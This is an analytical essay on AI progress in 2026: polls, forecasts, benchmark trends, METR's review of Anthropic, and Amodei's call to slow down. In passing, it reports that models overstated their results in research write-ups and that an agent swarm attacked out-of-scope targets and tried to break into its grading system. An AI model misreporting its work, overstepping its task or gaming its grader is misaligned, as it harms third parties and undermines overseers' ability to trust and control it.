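In Pew's February survey, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was right and 8% said it was too slow. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the small differences between their results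 mean little. But a large majority in every poll thought AI was advancing too fast, which suggests that most people have noticed its progress.

Telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast doesn't show that someone knows how fast it is advancing. Suppose one person believes that AI's abilities double every five years and would prefer ten. Another believes that they double every six months and is happy with that. Only the first will say that AI is moving too fast, even though the second thinks it is moving much faster. The answer depends on both the speed people believe in and the speed they would like, so a pollster can't infer either from it.

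In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked a more useful question, whether AI was developing faster than people had expected. Fifty-one percent said it was, 38% said about as fast as expected and 8% said slower, and the pattern was similar among graduates and non-graduates. This is good evidence for Amodei's view that the public underestimates AI, but it is also evidence against his view that the public has failed to notice how fast AI is advancing, since half of respondents knew they had expected slower progress. The question's main weakness is that it relies on memory, and some of the 38% may never have had an expectation.

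### Who guessed too low?

Forecasts with numbers and dates make a better test, because anyone can check them later. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in October, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly.

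Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel on which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same forecasting questions. Todd joined it in August 2025.

| What they forecast | The forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 (most people guessed lower) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
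| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 (well above the average guess) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's measure | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

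AI researchers made the largest error. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them, all with papers at leading conferences, estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

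These results support Amodei's claim that people underestimated AI progress, but not his explanation. He blamed a lack of recognition, which suggests that people would have seen how close AI was if they had looked. But superforecasters study a question before answering it, and the researchers work on AI, yet both groups predicted much slower progress than occurred. Few members of the public probably had an opinion about FrontierMath before they were asked, so their poor guesses about it are weak evidence of how they saw AI in general.

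Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and many were about test scores and revenue, which rose very quickly. But on the wider economy, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agreed with them. Someone who paid no attention to AI and assumed that most jobs would carry on as usual in 2026 would also have been about right.

Some people expected AI to advance faster than it has. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI passes human ability within about two years. The day before Patel released his interview, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the story against actual progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the story's speed, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July when they had more data. So people could overestimate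 AI, but only by predicting much faster progress than nearly everyone else did. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. Stretching Amodei's hunch of one to two years by the same factor gives one to six years. The rule comes from short forecasts about much smaller steps than a country of geniuses, so it may not hold for this one. But it does reflect a bias in Amodei's own group, in the opposite direction from the public's.

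### Why fast growth is hard to picture

Part of the problem that Amodei described at Davos is what psychologists call exponential growth bias, the habit of continuing a curve as if it were closer to a straight line. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index for five consecutive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Someone who kept adding the last year's increase of 93 would say 613. Most answers were far too low, and in some versions of the task about two-thirds of people gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience of things that grow.

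Todd described making a similar mistake in his review. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, about the same as a rise from 10% to 12%, but on a hard test, going from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. In the earlier example of two invented tests, the score on the harder one rose from 0.2% to 5% in three years. A forecaster who drew a straight line through those points would have expected about 10% three years later, but the score was 50%.

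Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found a more hopeful result in three studies of Americans in late March 2020, when coronavirus cases in the United States were rising steeply. In the first, people tended to see the growth as linear. In the other two, the researchers warned some participants about this mistake and asked them to avoid it. Those participants gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and became more willing to support social distancing. Amodei tries to do much the same for AI in his essays and interviews, and the studies suggest that it can work. But people in March 2020 could already see hospitals filling up, and newspapers printed the number of cases each day, whereas AI has no daily figure that means much to people who don't follow the field.

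That also limits how much growth bias can explain. In the experiments, people saw a series of numbers and continued it badly, but most of the public has never seen a chart of AI's abilities. The bias fits the forecasters in Todd's review better, since they knew the past scores. Guessing low is also a mistake only while growth continues. Once it slows, as it does in every epidemic, people who expected less than exponential growth turn out to be right. In early 2025, according to Todd, it was unclear whether AI would keep to its faster recent trend or return to the slower one before it. Many of the forecasts in his review were halfway between the two, which was sensible but turned out to be wrong.

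### Worry without much action

Most Americans already wanted the government to do more to regulate AI when Amodei spoke to Patel. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate it, up from 69% in April 2025. Over the same 11 months, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

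In his January essay, Amodei wrote that politics had shifted, and that by 2025–2026 many political decisions were about AI's opportunities rather than its risks. If so, politicians and the public were moving in opposite directions. His remark that the world was not acting describes governments better than it describes the public.

Public concern was just as strong later in the year. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that had recruited people at random, leaving out polls that anyone could sign up for. The wording affected the answers, and 37% chose a middle option when Pew offered one in June. But in all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio was about two to one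 in 2021, when Pew introduced the question slightly differently.

In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, about half of them very concerned and the rest somewhat. The question was about what AI "could potentially" do, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. Quinnipiac also asked it soon after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. On a separate question in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, so the share depends a good deal on the wording.

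In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Given four options for what the companies should do, 47% said they should slow down and 30% said they should stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. A CBS News poll that month also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

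But it's easy to agree with a pollster, and people seem not to apply their worries to themselves. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet only 30% of people with jobs were concerned that it might make their own obsolete. Pew found a similar but smaller gap in February, when 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. Some of the unworried workers may be right about their own jobs, but they can't nearly all be right. The polls come closest to what bothered Amodei in showing that many people accept that AI will change a great deal but don't expect it to change much for them.

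Where people have acted, it is hard to tell whether AI's abilities are the reason. In a March Quinnipiac poll, Americans opposed having an AI data center in their own community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. People have long raised such objections to large industrial buildings of any kind, but these were the only three reasons the poll listed, so it cannot show how many opponents were thinking about AI itself.

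None of this fully answers Amodei's complaint, which was about what people *talk* about. A poll that asks about AI can't measure how often people think about it unprompted. Someone may tell Quinnipiac that they fear for human survival and still vote based on food prices. Even voters who put AI first would have struggled to act on that in the midterm elections. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job.

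AI may instead become another of the hot-button issues that Amodei is tired of. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share of liberals had risen by 19 points, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In his January essay, Amodei blamed sensational talk of doom in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that he warned would leave the subject "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". But similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority.

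These polls are all American, and people elsewhere feel differently about AI. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that Gallup surveyed 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. We can't tell from this whether they had noticed how fast AI was improving, since people can feel positive about it because they know a lot about it or because they have barely thought about it.

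In September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Many of them already believed that AI was moving too fast and that the government should do more, but they may not want to hear that from Amodei, who runs an AI company.

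## Has AI progress slowed since February 2026?

The best public models have improved faster since Amodei's February 2026 interview than the earlier trend implied, and METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, thinks the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. Later events can't change what he meant by "the end of the exponential", but so far they mostly favour his forecast that human-level AI was close. However, most of this evidence comes from tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models still fail at some things that people find easy.

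### One scale for many tests

A single test can't track AI for long, because scores flatten near 100% even if ability keeps rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many tests. It builds on the formula from Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. The index can compare two models that were scored on different tests, as long as other models were scored on both. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

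Epoch AI found that the best score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The best models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year. Steady exponential progress would look like a straight line on this index, as it would on the scale that Ho and colleagues used. If progress slowed, the best score would rise by fewer points a year.

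The table lists each record since just before the interview, with the value of Epoch's trend line at the time. Epoch fitted the line to models from September 2024 to June 2026, so the last two trend values are extrapolated. The last two scores come from the 11 November issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156 | 157 |
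| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 159 | 158 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 | 160 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 162 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 166 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 168 |

The record rose by nearly 18 points in nine months, while the trend implied a rise of about 11. Most of the extra gain came in the autumn. In mid-August, no model had yet beaten Claude Fable 5 and the record was 2 points below the trend line, which could have been read as a slowdown.

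Epoch's forecast and its changes to old scores make the November score less surprising. Its method gave a 90% chance that the next record at that date would fall between about 164 and 174, so Claude Fable 5.2 was at the very top of that range. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in. Its September data listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 150, while a later page, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, lists it at 152. If every score has risen by 2 points through recalculation, the real gain since February is about 16 points, which is still well above the trend.

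On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The model was therefore one of the two most capable on the market, although its poor reception was partly responsible for OpenAI's flat sales, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources.

### A test that ran out

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* on the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

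Those two figures can't safely be compared directly because of the revision, but Epoch has also scored older models on the new version. The middle two scores below come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Model | Released | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 75% | 25% |
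| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 2.4% |

By the formula from Ho and colleagues, with a slope of 1, the pace of progress hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The score rose by 13 points in about a month and a half from GPT-5.5 to Claude Fable 5, then by less than 10 over about three months to GPT-6 Astra. But Claude Fable 5 failed on half as many problems as GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra failed on only a fifth as many as Claude Fable 5. In the formula, the first gain was 0.9 units of ability and the second was 1.7, so the second was about twice as large and took about twice as long. The best score is now 100%, so the tier can't measure any further progress.

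Unsolved research problems don't run out in this way. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit.

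A month later OpenAI settled how many steps a computer needs for a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, from 1965, takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal* that, in the usual mathematical model of such calculations, about *n* times the square root of log *n* steps are enough, and no method can do better.

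Proving unsolved theorems is part of Amodei's definition of a country of geniuses, so these results count in his favour. But a computer can check a proof, and he was already most confident about work that can be checked this way. Results in mathematics are weak evidence about whether models will soon write great novels or plan a mission to Mars.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

Public scores cover only the models that companies release. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data while preparing to sell shares. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, up to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's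 figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Even the lowest would mean that progress had barely sped up rather than slowed.

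When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies'.

A single jump could also look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose the index normally rises by 14 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 6. The index rises by 20 points that year, 1.4 times the usual rate, but by only 14 the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a jump of this kind. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because they kept improving at the faster rate.

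METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI helping with the research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from this that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. If METR is right, the speedup from AI is already well past the 15–20% Amodei gave in February and the 40% he mentioned as a later stage.

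Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
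2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to increase by the square of the improvement, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so after several months the researchers need a still larger boost, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But METR's first trial with programmers showed how badly people can misjudge their own speed-up. Kwa calculated that researchers had to be only 2.8 times as productive to make progress 1.8 times as fast. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference, so Cotra's figure and the staff's may agree only by coincidence.

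Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said much of this material could be interpreted in more than one way, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

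The redactions are a good reason to treat "twice as fast" as an informed judgement rather than a measurement. Public models also improved faster than the old trend, and anyone can look up their scores.

### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

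In early November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the amendment, Anthropic had published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the research is going.

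The filing is therefore evidence of what Anthropic believes will happen, but it adds little to METR's evidence about what has already happened. Some outsiders drew stronger conclusions from METR's evidence than the company did. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from mid-July had done so.

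Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, giving a central estimate just under 2 and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, since the data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was accurate, but it made Anthropic sound further from its threshold than its own figures indicated.

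### Did Anthropic's research contradict Amodei?

In June, several articles said AI progress had slowed. The original was a Mashable article by Chris Taylor, which Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic CEO says AI growth is exponential. Anthropic research says otherwise* (2026) reprints in full. Taylor contrasted Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* with two of Anthropic's system cards. In the card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had seen no lasting doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

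That is consistent with exponential growth. If ability had been doubling every year, a doubled pace would mean doubling every six months, which is also exponential. Claude Fable 5 set a new record on the Epoch index and fell almost exactly on the 14-points-a-year line, so progress had not slowed when Anthropic published the card.

The other quotation is a slightly better argument against Amodei. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, "not AI assistance", and that early claims of large gains from AI had not held up. The gains are evidence that progress was continuing, but the attribution seems to conflict with Amodei's statement in February that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work. Both can be true if AI was saving programmers time while people still had the important ideas. In the spring,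 the quotation was a reason to doubt that AI was compounding its own progress, but METR's findings have since weakened that argument.

The article also relied on Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the idea that scale is enough, who had warned in 2022 of diminishing returns. His warning was about scaling in general, so it doesn't show what Anthropic had found in its own models.

Six days later, Mitchell (2026) cited Mashable in *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Is Growing Exponentially. His Own Researchers Disagree* and went further, writing that Anthropic's research pointed to a "scaling wall". She quoted nothing from either card to support this. As evidence of a plateau, she mentioned MMLU, an old test on which the best models already scored near the maximum. She also said the next major version of Claude would be an important sign of who was right. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly below Claude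 Fable 5 on the Epoch index, which might have encouraged her, but Claude Fable 5.2 then beat Claude Fable 5 by about 11 points.

### What the models still get wrong

Better evidence against Amodei came in the autumn, from tests of the abilities that a country of geniuses would need. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

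Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results don't show how well they can invent one. Epoch tested only one research problem, and the models it tested fairly were from June and July. Still, one would expect a team of Nobel Prize winners to do much better than 15%.

This result is compatible with METR's estimate, because an AI that writes code and runs experiments overnight can make a researcher much faster without having good ideas of its own. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

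Models also make mistakes on questions that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, 24 November) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Problems with seeing images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

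Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do and hide the worst. This matters for long tasks, where small mistakes add up. If a model gets each step of a 50-step job right 97% of the time, it will finish the job without a mistake only about 22% of the time. A good agent catches some of its own errors, so it would do better in practice, but Amodei's definition requires AI that can work alone for weeks.

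Models score worse on the exam than they would on a random set of easy questions, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. It also measures models at only one moment, so it can't show whether they are becoming more reliable. It is evidence that the end point Amodei describes is further off than the mathematics suggests, but it has little bearing on whether progress has slowed.

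Progress is becoming difficult to measure. Early in 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI noted that Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in METR's time-horizon tests, which made it hard to tell how much better it was than earlier models. The apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artifact. By 20 November METR had the same difficulty more widely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

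### The one-to-three-year hunch after ten months

Amodei's even-odds forecast covers February 2027 to February 2029, a period that has not begun, so it can't have failed yet. It hasn't come true early either, because a country of geniuses could make major contributions to model training without human help, and METR found in October that Anthropic's AI could not. Anthropic's earlier prediction of late 2026 or early 2027 is more likely to fail, since only a few months of that period remain.

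Some forecasters have moved towards Amodei's dates. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues, from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They define this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as Amodei's definition. They also expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, under even their most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implies.

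METR's report influenced their new forecast more than anything else, so the forecast is not independent support for Amodei's. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, this group probably has too. Their original story also predicted faster progress than has occurred.

Even so, Amodei's hunch looks more likely to be right than it did in February. It depended on progress continuing at about its old pace, and progress has been faster. It also depended on AI becoming more useful in AI research, which seems to have happened sooner than he suggested. His own main technical doubt was about work that nobody can check quickly. That doubt is about as strong as it was, because nearly all the new evidence comes from tests and proofs.

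## How does the phrase fit with his later call to slow down?

On 12 September 2026, seven months after the Patel interview, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He asked for a slowdown because he did not expect one to happen by itself. The essay therefore fits the view that "the end of the exponential" meant the arrival of human-level AI, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that he was predicting a slowdown.

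### Spring and June

In the spring Amodei told the Financial Times "There's no end to the rainbow", and said that nothing was slowing.

His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was about the speed of government. In it, Amodei compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the ancient tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported laws that made companies disclose their safety tests, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. Amodei now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, modelled on how the United States regulates aircraft:

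- A qualified outside body would test every model above a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only a risk of those four kinds.
- Companies would have to protect their models from theft and report serious safety incidents promptly.

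In Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), Amodei described the proposal as a power to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026) called it far more aggressive than what most people had suggested. In a framework released the same month, Anthropic (2026) also asked governments to fund efforts to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

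Still, the June plan did not require slower progress. A company could improve its models as fast as it liked, as long as each one passed its tests. Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might one day need rules more like those for nuclear material, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

But he had become more hopeful about the public. In February he had complained that people weren't paying attention, but in June he wrote of a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI and said that Treebeard and his forest were waking up. He also rejected the popular industry idea that AI only needed better marketing, because he thought people were right to worry.

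Some programmers who discussed the essay online called it regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. They suspected that Anthropic wanted to outlaw its competitors, especially those that let anyone download their models. The charge has some basis. Large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones, and regulators would probably be stricter about downloadable models because a developer can't recall them once people have copies. But the same law would let the government block Anthropic's own best models, which is a large risk to take for an advantage over competitors.

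In a long Bloomberg interview that June, Amodei used the phrase "smooth exponential" to describe Anthropic's growth as a company, according to the summary in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), so the remark isn't evidence of how he saw AI progress. He had applied the idea to AI itself in an earlier Bloomberg interview, in January. *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026) reports that he described a "Moore's Law" for cognitive ability, which doubled every 4 to 12 months depending on the measure.

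### The September essay

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and he gave two reasons.

The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought that, if left unchecked, this could move too fast for people to understand and control the systems. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which supports his claim that progress had sped up.

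The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

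He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support.
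3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking whether each side complies.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. That step makes a promise to slow down easier to verify, but does not slow anything down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described three measures meant to give the public more information: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute.

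### Predicting a slowdown and asking for one

Recommending slower progress is different from predicting it. A recommendation usually rests on a forecast of what will happen if people don't follow it. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug for high blood pressure doesn't expect the pressure to fall without it.

If Amodei had thought in February that AI was about to level off, he would have had much less reason to write the September essay, because safety researchers would have got extra time without a deliberate slowdown. He was concerned because AI's exponential growth was continuing, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes him as calling it a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

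When Amodei proposed slowing down, he wrote that AI was already speeding up. He didn't present the proposal as insurance in case progress continued, although someone unsure whether it would continue could recommend slowing down for that reason.

He also did not ask for a plateau. He wrote that "progress will still seem fast" and that companies would go on training models. An exponential can slow down and remain an exponential, if the doubling time gets longer. Suppose that AI is three doublings away from some dangerous level of ability:

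- If ability doubles every 12 months, AI gets there in three years.
- If AI research tools cut the doubling time to 6 months, AI gets there in 18 months.
- If companies then agree to return to the old pace, they gain 18 months.

Those numbers are invented, but they are close to what Amodei hoped for. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. In this example, companies could gain that time just by undoing the recent acceleration.

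Amodei wanted to slow down now because the models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have done much with the delay. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for such dangers was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. His argument works only for someone who believes that models have come a long way and are getting close to something important, which is also what he had told Patel.

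### Did he change his mind?

Amodei changed his mind about policy. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, points out that in January Amodei thought slowing or stopping AI was fundamentally impossible, because authoritarian states would carry on if democracies held back. Puel calls Amodei's September essay a reversal.

The reversal was smaller than it sounds. Amodei still feared that authoritarian states would get ahead, and he wanted a slowdown that preserved the American lead. In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). But he had come to accept that companies in democracies could slow down somewhat without losing.

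It is less clear whether he changed his mind about how fast AI would advance. In February he told Patel that the technology had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. In September CBS News put out a clip under a title saying that he "didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress". The two statements may not conflict, because his February remark was about the previous three years, while the September essay dates the acceleration to the summer. The clip's title is an editor's summary and doesn't make clear which period he had misjudged.

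He had probably underestimated something, because he described a gradual speed-up to Patel and didn't suggest that the pace might double within the year. If he did revise his view, he came to expect faster progress, the opposite of what we would expect if the slowdown reading were right.

### Agreement and suspicion

Other AI leaders backed Amodei within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Altman said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though his company SpaceX rents data center capacity to Anthropic and gains from its goodwill. Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed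 too.

The rivals who echoed Amodei's call were under pressure to say something. A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Agreeing with the essay also committed them to very little. Over the next two months the record score on the Epoch index kept rising faster than its earlier trend, but this broke no promise, since Amodei had never proposed to halt releases.

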